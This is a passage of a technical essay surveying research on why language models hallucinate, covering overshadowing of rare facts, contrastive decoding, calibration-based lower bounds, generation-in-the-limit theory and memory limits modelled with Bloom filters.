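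Such patterns don't establish a cause, so Huang and colleagues also altered the network. They ran a model on a rare prompt and on its common counterpart, then scored each internal connection by how much the difference between the two runs pushed the output towards the rare answer. Removing the low-scoring connections corrected the model's answer in several examples. These successes are less surprising because the researchers chose the number of connections to remove that gave the strongest preference for the right answer. Still, removing connections adds no knowledge, so the model must already have stored something about the rare fact.

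### Whether larger models do worse

Zhang and colleagues conclude that common facts overshadow rare ones more in larger models, because these models compress their data more efficiently and merge rare patterns into common ones. The researchers also note that larger models memorise more of their training data. Both can be true because HR measures only one kind of error.

In a hypothetical example, a small model answers 200 of 1,000 rare prompts correctly, gives the common answer to 400 and gives another wrong answer to 400. A larger model answers 400 correctly, gives the common answer to 540 and gives another wrong answer to 60. If both models recall the common facts perfectly, R rises from 40% to 54% even though the number of errors falls from 800 to 600. The common answer accounts for half of the small model's errors and 90% of the larger model's.

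This reconciles the two findings but doesn't show that size has the claimed effect. In the table above, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has a lower R than the 160-million one at 10:1, and a higher R than the 2.8-billion one at 100:1. The comparison with Llama-2 doesn't isolate size either, because the models also differ in design and earlier training. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, larger models began to overshadow sooner but recovered faster, so the small model would do better if tested early in training and the large model if tested later.

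Results on practical tasks are mixed as well. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines how often models invent names of software packages when they write code. Earlier tests had found that smaller models in a family tended to invent more names, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 3.63% of its package mentions, compared with 4.09% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models may also differ in post-training, so the gap may not be due to size.

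### Restoring the lost words

If the distinguishing words have lost influence, a decoding method might restore it without any new training. Zhang and colleagues call theirs CoDA, and it is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses words by comparing two sets of probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The method masks one word of the prompt at a time and obtains the model's probabilities for the next word with and without it.
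2. It keeps only plausible candidates, meaning those with at least 1% of the top candidate's probability.
3. It compares the two sets of probabilities to find a masked word that the model has largely ignored. Candidates that are plausible only when the word is present also count in this comparison.
4. It subtracts each candidate's log-probability without the word from its log-probability with the word, then picks the candidate with the highest result. For candidates that are plausible only with the word present, it subtracts a small substitute value.

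In one of the paper's examples, a Qwen model was asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning and answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose Bengio has a probability of 0.30 with the word "African" in the request and 0.40 without it, while a suitable African researcher has a probability of 0.10 with the word and 0.01 without it. Greedy decoding picks Bengio. The contrastive scores are ln(0.30/0.40), or −0.29, for Bengio and ln(0.10/0.01), or 2.30, for the African researcher, so choosing the higher score selects the African researcher.

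Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are old by current standards. On MemoTrap, where the model is told to give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending, Llama's accuracy rose from 28.8% with greedy decoding to 41.9%. On NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in a document and tests whether the model follows the document, Llama's accuracy rose from 8.5% to 26.8%. The largest gain was on the team's synthetic data, where Mistral went from 21.6% to 49.5%. On general tests with Llama, accuracy fell by 1.8 points on HellaSwag and 1.5 on MMLU, and rose slightly on three others.

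The gains support the idea that the right answer is often available but outweighed. They don't show how often this happens with rare facts about the world, because MemoTrap and NQ-Swap mainly test whether a model follows its prompt. On NQ-Swap, the "correct" answer is usually false in reality. Most answers on that test were still wrong after the correction, so either the method recovers only part of the lost influence or the errors also have another cause.

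### Evidence from ordinary language

Researchers saw stored knowledge override a prompt before anyone called this overshadowing. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models whether one statement follows from another in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They replaced the first statement with an unrelated one about the same people or things, so that the answer should almost always be no. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply that he is a politician from Texas. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to say wrongly that the second statement followed if they judged it true when asked about it separately.

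McKenna and colleagues then changed the names but kept the logic the same. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the valid inferences with the original names, 66.5% with rarely mentioned names and 55.3% with common ones, so familiarity with a name seemed to hinder it. LLaMA and PaLM, which had received no post-training, showed similar biases, which suggests that the biases came from pretraining. But the researchers inferred what the training data contained from the models' answers, without checking the data itself.

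OLMo is an open model with public training data, which allows a more direct check. Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked it to name outstanding male nurses, and it named footballers and a woman. By their count, the training data contained 112,177 mentions of the more common combination and 5,124 of the rarer one. A fact mentioned thousands of times is not obscure, so this result supports their argument that competition matters as well as rarity. However, this was one of only five prompts, which they presented as examples of serious errors.

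Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, tested a related idea more systematically. They measure how strongly a group of words in the prompt is associated with an output:

association = log [P(output given the words) / P(output)]

If a name appears in 2% of all outputs but in 40% of those where the prompt contains certain words, the association between those words and the name is ln(40/2), or about 3.0. On this account, a hallucination occurs when the strongest association with a false output exceeds the strongest one with the true output. The responsible words can be found by replacing the rest of the prompt at random and seeing which words keep producing the same falsehood. Given the web address of one research paper, GPT-4o described a much more famous one, on the training method Adam. Fragments of the address still triggered the mistake when the rest of the prompt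 was nonsense.

Sun and colleagues compared how often a group of words triggered a falsehood in OLMo with how often training documents containing those words also contained the false output. The correlation was 0.72. This is good evidence that the competing associations come from the training data, and it doesn't depend on synthetic facts. It is weaker evidence of amplification, because a model that reproduced each association at its rate in the data would also show a high correlation.

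Recent models still fail to use facts they know. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists until a final detail ruled one out. Without web access, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, made 61% of its errors on questions where it gave the relevant facts correctly when asked separately. Its error rate fell from 23.9% at that setting to 6.2% at a high one. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, there were no errors in six of the eight model configurations.

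Hu and colleagues found fewer errors in every setting when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, the opposite of what a simple version of the overshadowing view predicts. For Claude at the low setting, the error rate was 17.4% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34.2% otherwise. One likely reason is that a model has more information about famous people and can rule them out more easily. Hu and colleagues suggest that the competition is between specific associations, such as a person and an award, rather than between names. That would reconcile the results with the overshadowing view, but they could not measure how often those associations occurred in the training data.

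Popularity has a clearer effect when a model must recall a fact without answer choices. For *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked three models who wrote 9,108 academic papers. The error rate, which combined invented and missing names, exceeded 98% for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt required names and included no option to decline. When GPT-4o instead chose among four lists of authors for the least cited papers, it scored 79% after correction for chance. It did worse when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, so part of that score may come from matching names to a topic.

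These errors don't necessarily mean that famous authors displaced obscure ones. Often no famous paper has nearly the same title as an obscure one, and a model can still produce a plausible name from the general pattern. By one rough measure, the invented names also didn't exaggerate the ethnic mix of the dataset. Chinese names made up 16.2% of the names in the dataset and 17.3% of those the models invented, and the overall mix of ethnic groups was similarly close. Within some groups, however, the models drew on a narrower range of names than the real literature contains.

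## The view that good statistical fit produces false statements

A model can also produce false statements without exaggerating anything. Some theorists argue that hallucination follows from matching the training data well, because a statement that people are likely to write can be false when a model writes it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a post about Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at a restaurant called Salumeria last Tuesday. After the word "tuna", a good predictor gives high probabilities to "sandwich" and "salad", since people often write such posts. If a model uses the same probabilities to write posts, nearly all of them will be false, because nothing in the data determines what a particular person ate on a particular day.

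Kalai and Vempala call facts like Ida Renshaw's birthday arbitrary. The argument doesn't apply to what they call systematic facts, which follow from rules, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

### From judging statements to writing them

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues gave the argument a more general form. They proved that a calibrated model can write few falsehoods only if its probabilities separate true statements from false ones. Where nothing in the data separates them, the model must write falsehoods. The proof uses a finite set of plausible statements and the following quantities:

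- V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- p is the distribution that the training text comes from, which never produces an error, and p̂ is the model's distribution.
- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes a statement at random from p̂.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on an "Is it valid?" test. Half of the test statements come from p, and half are errors picked at random from E. A statement counts as "valid" if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as "invalid" otherwise.
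- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that p̂ gives to all statements above the threshold of 1/|E| and the total that p gives to the same statements.

The result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the only mistakes on the test are errors classified as valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. It therefore adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

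Below the threshold, the only mistakes are true statements that the test rejects. Twice the fraction of test items that are such mistakes equals the probability that training text falls below the threshold. The probability that the model's text falls there differs from this by at most δ. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability below the threshold, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest is the probability of errors, and adding the results for the two sides of the threshold gives the inequality.

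For example, suppose a town has 1,000 residents and the training text consists of statements of their birthdays, with each statement equally common. There are then 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. A model has learned everyone's name but has seen only 800 birthdays. If it is calibrated, it gives 80% of its probability to those 800 statements and spreads the other 20% evenly over every possible birthday for the remaining 200 residents. Each of these possible statements gets a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold, so the test rejects the 200 true ones. They make up 10% of the test, and doubling this gives 20%.

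| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated: 80% on the known birthdays | 10% | 0% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Cautious: 95% on the known birthdays | 10% | 15% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Repeats only the known birthdays | 10% | 20% | None | 0% |
| Has learned nothing: all dates equally likely | 50% | 0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The model that only repeats known birthdays never makes a false statement. But it assigns zero probability to 200 true statements, so its log-loss on new text is infinite.

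Log-loss pushes δ towards zero, by the rescaling argument given earlier for calibration. Here the rescaled group is the set of statements above the threshold. As the scaling factor moves away from 1, the average loss initially changes at a rate equal to p̂'s total probability for the group minus p's, which is either δ or −δ. The cautious model gives 95% of its probability to statements that make up 80% of the text. If training lowers that share to 80%, the average loss falls by 0.14, but the rate of false statements rises from 5% to 20%.

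The loss in this argument is an average over fresh text from the same source. Pretraining comes close to this when the model trains on most of a huge corpus only once. A model that trains on a small dataset many times can lower its training loss by memorizing the data, and the argument then gives no reason to expect a small δ.

The inequality is useful only when errors far outnumber valid statements. With one right answer and one wrong one, |V|/|E| is 1 and the inequality gives no useful lower bound. Kalai and colleagues prove separately that, for questions with C options and one correct answer, err is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest test error that any model of the same type could achieve.

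They apply this to trigram models, an older technique that predicts each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model uses only the words "out of". It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time if both sentences are equally common.

More training data would not fix the trigram model's errors, but using a better type of model would. Kalai and colleagues give a recent example of the same problem. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered that DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled it out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

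### Estimating what the training data left out

Calculating a number from the inequality for arbitrary facts requires knowing how much the training data left out. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's, provides this from the data. It uses the share of examples that appear exactly once to estimate the probability that the next example will be new.

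Suppose that ten statements of birthdays include eight of Einstein's, one of Renshaw's and one of a neighbour's. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it does not appear among the other nine. The next statement from the same source should be new with roughly the same probability. Kalai and colleagues call the share of statements that appear only once the singleton rate. The share of people who appear only once is higher, at two in three. Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate of the probability that the next one is new, but with a million, a guarantee that they use in their proof puts the estimate within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value with 99% probability.

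Kalai and colleagues then assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. If the training data never answer a question, nothing the model has learned bears on it, and one can imagine that the answer is drawn after training has ended. For such questions, the test is right only half the time on average. So err_iiv is at least about half of the probability that the data left out, and the factor of 2 in the inequality restores the whole of it. With a probability of at least 99%,

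err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

For birthdays, m is 364, so 2/m is about 0.5%. With a singleton rate of 20%, the theorem gives the following limits:

| Training examples | Sampling term | Lower limit for any model | Upper limit for one calibrated learner |
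|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | None | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% − δ | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% − δ | 20.1% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that a singleton rate of 20% should lead to hallucination on at least 20% of birthday facts. Before subtracting δ, however, the theorem gives a lower bound of about 18% with 100 million examples and only about 8% with one million. The bound is lower with one million examples because the sampling term allows for more chance variation in a smaller sample and has loose constants, not because models do better with less data.

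The upper limit comes from a learner that stores every answer in its training data. On other questions, it abstains as often as people do in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random. It never gets Renshaw's birthday wrong, because her obituary is in the data. All its errors are about people whose birthdays it has never seen, and the singletons only indicate how common such people are. It also amplifies nothing, because its wrong dates are spread evenly over the year, as the true dates are in this theorem.

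The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the data. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when these conditions fail. But the theorem leaves out partial clues. A name may suggest a nationality or a decade of birth, so a model may do better than chance on some facts that nobody could work out exactly.

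The singleton rate explains why models seldom get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the data, but it explains invented references less well. Authors advertise their work on personal pages and in CVs and publication lists, so few references should appear only once. Models invent references anyway, and they often name the wrong authors even for highly cited papers. Kalai and Vempala conclude that such errors are not statistically necessary and suggest that limited model capacity may cause them.

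Older evidence supports this. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. The ideal learner needs only one document. Because real models improve gradually with repetition, they also make errors on facts they have seen, and the singleton bound does not count those errors.

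### Changing the share of one-off facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by varying the singleton rate. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The models generated new statements without a prompt. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

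The slope is half what a perfectly calibrated model would show. This is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Some of the errors must also come from using a bigram model, which sees only one preceding item and so can easily attach a director to someone else's film.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately disturbed the calibration while keeping the singleton rate unchanged. When they gave about 6% of the training examples extra weight, the hallucination rate halved in some cases. They repeated the experiment with four small, older language models, which they fine-tuned on 10,000 invented biographies. For T5-small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving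 slowly without the repetition.

The method depends on the model. For two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

Repeating some of the facts in T5-small's training data reduced hallucination, the opposite of what happens in overshadowing. Miao and Kearns suggest that the repeated facts draw probability away from uncertain statements, many of which are false. This works because the model isn't asked for a particular fact. Getting better at reciting other people's birthdays doesn't help a model answer a question about Renshaw's, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model may produce the repeated facts too often. Amplification could therefore reduce errors in open-ended writing while increasing them on questions about rare facts.

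### Statements outside the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives any probability to a statement outside its training data. Hallucination requires innovation, since the theory assumes that all the training statements are true. Das and Srivastava proved that the reverse almost always holds too. If a model innovates, then

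probability that it hallucinates ≥ 1 − K/|U|

where K is the largest number of true statements there could be and |U| is the number of statements not in the training data.

The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. At most K of them are true, so each is true with a probability of at most K/|U|. Picking one unseen statement that the model might produce is enough, since that statement is almost certainly false. If at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true, an innovating model hallucinates with a probability of at least 99.9%.

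This theorem would hold even if a model produced a falsehood only once in a billion attempts, so Das and Srivastava also derived a lower bound on the rate. With probability at least 1 − ε, at least a fraction 1 − K/(ε|U|) of the model's new output is false. In the same example, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 98% of the new output is false.

This bound does not depend on the size of the training set. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound contains an error term that grows with the training set until the bound becomes vacuous, which left open the possibility that enough data could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava rule that out for any model that continues to innovate.

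The weak point is the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned to add can give "4,817 + 2,206 = 7,023" a much higher probability than any other total, even if the sum isn't in its training data. Das and Srivastava tested how well their conclusion holds when the assumption fails, using simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each new text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be possible reviews closely tracked the share that was new. But this tested whether a text made sense as a review, not whether it was true, and simple models of this kind often write nonsense.

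Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that the assumption leaves almost no room for discovery. They point out that AI models helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, so new output can clearly be true. They therefore separate a "frontier" of plausible candidates from the mass of unseen statements that are almost all false. If every candidate on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, then

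α/(1 − α) ≤ discoveries / hallucinations ≤ β/(1 − β)

where both counts are expected values for the frontier alone. If every candidate has an even chance of being true, a model makes one discovery for each hallucination. If the chance is one in ten, it makes one discovery for every nine.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects. They counted an output as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Datasets with more singletons led to more discoveries in both model families they tested, and differences in data variety did not explain this. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

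This complicates the case for removing one-off facts from training data. The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the data, and a model's discoveries and hallucinations both come from this missing part. The number of each depends on how well the data distinguish likely candidates from unlikely ones, which they do not do at all for strangers' birthdays.

### Avoiding errors by covering less

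Another line of theory does not use probabilities. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game in which an opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates. The opponent reveals its strings one at a time and must eventually reveal them all. After each one, an algorithm must produce a valid string that the opponent has not yet revealed. The algorithm receives no feedback on whether its answers are right. It succeeds if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes.

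*Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) recounts E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that no algorithm can always identify the language in such a game, even for some simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can still learn to produce valid strings for any list of candidate languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Suppose there are four candidate sets: all whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8. The opponent has picked the multiples of 4. An algorithm that uses the first set consistent with the examples will choose all whole numbers and keep that choice, because no example can rule it out. It may then produce numbers outside the opponent's set, such as 3 and 7, forever.

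*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, which arranges the consistent candidate languages in a chain, each contained in the one before, and chooses from far down the chain. If the opponent has shown 8 and 24, the algorithm produces other multiples of 8, which are all valid but leave out numbers such as 4 and 12. When the opponent shows 12, the algorithm drops the multiples of 8 and moves up to the multiples of 4. Once the true language has a permanent place in the chain, every language further down is a subset of it, so choosing from any of them produces only valid output.

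The method avoids errors by covering less of the language. With an infinite list of candidates, the chain can contain smaller and smaller subsets, so the output may be a vanishing share of the language. According to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether some such trade-off was unavoidable.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) answered that question for a large family of language models. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones (mode collapse). Kleinberg and Wei later showed that the loss of coverage need not be severe. For every countable list of languages, an algorithm can stop producing invalid strings and still produce at least half of the language,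 measured by density. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the opponent may reveal the other half first, and revealed strings do not count as new.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, changed the rules to let errors continue forever, provided their long-run share stays within a limit. For example, an algorithm that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes mistakes in only about 1% of the first 1,024 steps, and that share tends to zero. Even with a limit of zero, algorithms can handle some collections of languages that none could handle with finitely many errors.

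They also proved that for every error rate above zero, there is a collection that an algorithm can handle at that rate but at no lower one. However, they constructed a collection for which an algorithm can eventually stop making mistakes, but only by covering a vanishing share of the language, and no amount of hallucination increases that share.

These differences in error rate arise only for uncountable collections, whose members cannot all be put in a list, even an infinite one. The languages that computer programs can define are countable, because the programs themselves can be listed, so the results do not predict an error rate for any real model. The game also has no prompts and no false examples, and "after some point" could mean after more text than people will ever write.

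The trade-off is still relevant to amplification, because an algorithm that keeps to a safe part of the language over-represents that part. Doing so keeps its output valid, and it risks producing something false if it covers more of the language.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using computability theory, that no language model can avoid hallucination altogether. Their proof, by diagonalisation, covers any family of models that a program can list one by one. They number the models and the questions, then define the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model in the family is then wrong about at least one question, although a program could compute all the true answers.

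This argument doesn't depend on any assumption about training data or calibration, but it defines the correct answers specifically so that the models get them wrong. It gives no reason to expect errors on ordinary questions about birthdays or capitals. It also counts any answer other than the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues reply that a model without hallucinations is easy to build. It could combine a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and output "I don't know" for everything else. This is compatible with what Xu and colleagues show, that no model can answer every question correctly, because a model that outputs "I don't know" has not hallucinated in the usual sense.

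The reply is also consistent with the statistical bounds. Suppose a model of the town gives 80% of its probability to the known birthdays and the other 20% to "I don't know". It makes no false statements. Its δ is 20% because the training text never contains "I don't know", so the lower bound falls to zero. Kalai and Vempala likewise say that their theorem does not make hallucination inevitable, since post-training can reduce it while making the model less calibrated. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues list the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception.

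Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining data would not be enough to prevent false statements. If people decline to answer a certain kind of question 30% of the time, a calibrated model will also decline 30% of the time and answer the rest, even when it has never seen the answer. To avoid these errors, the model has to decline more often than the people who wrote its training data.

Abstention can also prevent errors that more training data cannot. Kalai and colleagues consider questions that ask a model to decrypt a message without the key. If the model can't break the cipher and the training data always contain the correct decryption, a calibrated model will almost always answer falsely, however many examples it has seen. "I don't know" would be a valid answer to each question.

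A calculator and a database answer a narrow set of questions, so they show only that avoiding hallucination is possible. A general assistant has to answer questions its developers did not foresee and decline those where it would be guessing. To do this, it needs some internal sign of when it is guessing. Developers also have less reason to train it to abstain while common tests reward guesses.

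## The view that limited memory produces false recognition

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that a model with too little memory cannot reliably tell the facts it has seen from other statements, so it cannot reliably avoid guessing about missing facts by answering "I don't know" to everything else. They assume perfect training, data without errors and a closed world, in which every statement outside the training data counts as false. They prove that even under these assumptions, the best use of limited memory under log-loss is to recognise every fact and also accept some falsehoods with equal confidence.

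### Recognising members of a set

Computer scientists call this task membership testing, which means deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. A classic tool for it is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom devised in 1970 to save memory. It consists of a row of bits, all initially 0, and several hash functions. A hash function turns any text into a position in the row that looks random but is always the same for that text. To store "Ida Renshaw was born on 14 March", the filter computes, say, seven positions and sets those bits to 1. To check a statement, it computes that statement's seven positions and accepts the statement if those bits are all 1.

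A Bloom filter always accepts a stored statement, because the bits set for it never return to 0. The false statement "Ida Renshaw was born on 3 June" corresponds to a different set of seven bits. Usually at least one of them is 0, so the filter rejects the statement. But other stored statements may have set all seven, in which case the filter accepts the false date, and its output is the same as for a stored one. To limit such mistakes to 1% of false statements, the filter needs about 9.6 bits per stored statement, however long the statements are.

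If falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, a memory that accepts every fact and 1% of falsehoods needs at least about 6.6 bits per fact. Each state of the memory accepts 1% of the possible statements, so the chance that it accepts all of n randomly selected facts is 0.01ⁿ. To have a suitable state for almost every selection, the memory needs about 100ⁿ states, which takes log₂ 100 bits per fact, or about 6.6.

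### The cost of each fact

Guo and Li extend this result to models that give each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. They write μ_K for the distribution of scores on facts and μ_N for the distribution on falsehoods. If the facts are a random and vanishingly small share of all plausible statements, the memory needed per fact is

KL(μ_K‖μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂[μ_K(x)/μ_N(x)]

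where the sum runs over the possible scores x. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if facts and falsehoods receive the same scores, and grows as the two distributions separate. For given limits on the errors, the theorem takes the pair of distributions with the smallest divergence. No model can use less memory, because its scores can't contain more information about which statements are true than its memory does. The researchers also prove that some method comes arbitrarily close to this minimum.

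Suppose that every fact and 1% of falsehoods score 0.99, and that all other falsehoods score 0. Facts receive only one score, so the sum has a single term, log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits. The table gives the number of bits for other error rates, and what each rate implies if there are a million plausible falsehoods for each fact.

| Share of falsehoods accepted | Bits per fact | Falsehoods accepted per fact |
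|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 10 |

Each tenfold reduction in the number of falsehoods a model accepts requires another 3.3 bits per fact, so a model can use 50% more memory and still accept a thousand falsehoods for each fact. Guo and Li conclude that removing all such errors would take unlimited memory, but this holds only as the number of falsehoods per fact grows without limit. With a million falsehoods per fact, recording the facts exactly takes about 21.4 bits each.

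Poor recognition of statements leads to wrong answers, even though recognising statements and answering questions are different tasks. Suppose a model scores all 365 possible birthdays for Renshaw and picks at random among those with the highest score. If it has a 1% probability of accepting each false date, an average of 3.6 false dates tie with the correct one, 14 March, and the model answers correctly 27% of the time. At 0.1%, it is correct 84% of the time. If the model has never read about a person, it should reject every date and abstain. But it accepts at least one date for 97% of such people at the 1% rate, and for 31% at the 0.1% rate.

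### Why falsehoods score as high as facts

A model with limited memory could instead forget some facts, or give every statement an intermediate score. The table compares these strategies for a model with at most 2 bits of memory per fact, using the average loss on facts plus the average loss on falsehoods.

| Strategy | Scores | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Use no memory | 0.5 for everything | 1.39 |
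| Forget half the facts and accept 1.6% of falsehoods | 0.97 if accepted, 0.34 otherwise | 1.02 |
| Recognise every fact and accept 25% of falsehoods | 0.80 if accepted, 0 otherwise | 0.63 |

Forgetting facts leads to a high log-loss because the loss is infinite when a true statement scores 0. The model can't tell forgotten facts from the falsehoods it rejects, so it must give them all a moderate score. Giving a falsehood it is unsure about a score that no fact receives doesn't reduce the loss either, because if the model can separate that statement from the facts, it can score it 0 without using any more memory.

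Guo and Li prove that only the last kind of strategy in the table is optimal. It gives the same score, x\*, to every fact and to a share q\* of falsehoods, and gives 0 to the remaining falsehoods. The memory per fact is log₂(1/q\*), so the memory budget alone determines the share of falsehoods the model accepts. Raising the threshold for acceptance does not help, because any threshold that excludes these falsehoods also excludes every fact.

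A model that makes yes-or-no decisions can accept fewer falsehoods with the same memory if it also rejects some facts. With 6.6 bits per fact, it can recognise all the facts while accepting 1% of falsehoods. If it rejects 10% of the facts, it can accept as few as about 0.4% of falsehoods, and if it rejects half, about 0.0025%. Rejecting more facts therefore reduces hallucination, but the model also abstains on some questions whose answers it has seen.

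The theorem guarantees that a model is equally confident in all the statements it accepts, but that confidence need not be high. If training gives facts a weight of λ relative to falsehoods, the best score for accepted statements is λ/(λ + q\*). With equal weights and a q\* of 1%, that is 0.99. If the weights match the real proportions, with a million falsehoods per fact, it is 0.0001. Such a model would be calibrated and would not state anything confidently, true or false. A model will therefore be highly confident in the falsehoods it accepts only if training gives facts far more weight than their share of plausible statements.

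These errors also don't require amplification. In the theorem, the accepted falsehoods are a random selection, so common answers have no advantage over rare ones. A real model may still favour common facts in what it stores. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites analyses in which limited capacity leads a model to store frequent knowledge before rare facts. That explains why the model loses rare facts, but not why it would replace them with a common answer.

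### Tests on small and fine-tuned models

Guo and Li tested the theory on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The models had two layers and 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, and the "facts" were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Each training step included all the facts and an equal number of newly generated falsehoods. As predicted, some falsehoods scored as high as the facts. The scores contained about 12% more information than the minimum for the models' error rates, so the errors were close to the optimal form. However, the scores of both facts and falsehoods spread out when facts carried little weight in training, which Guo and Li attribute to the network's design.

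The theory fits best when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. In further runs, models used 12–17% more memory than the theoretical minimum when facts made up 3% of all possible strings, and 40–45% more when they made up 30%. These models also had very little memory. In one run at 3%, the minimum was 1.7 bits per fact, which is only enough to keep the share of falsehoods accepted as facts to about 30%.

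The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 facts. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. In some runs the facts were random 13-digit IDs, and in others they were real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and valid check digits. Across 12 runs, the excess over the minimum was 14–22%, with no clear difference between IDs and ISBNs. Pretraining made learning faster but did not improve the final trade-off. In one run the model stored 3.44 bits per ISBN. With that much memory, even an ideal model that recognised every real ISBN would accept about 9% of the false ones.

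These experiments support the predicted form of the errors but don't show that the networks had run out of space. The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and describes its estimates as lower bounds. The tasks differed, but the gap suggests that something other than the number of parameters limited Guo and Li's adapters.

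The models used to support this view also learned from falsehoods labelled as false, which pretraining does not provide. Pretraining discourages some falsehoods indirectly, because raising the probability of one next word lowers the probability of others, but it doesn't train a model to judge whether a whole statement is true.

### Unseen facts and blurred facts

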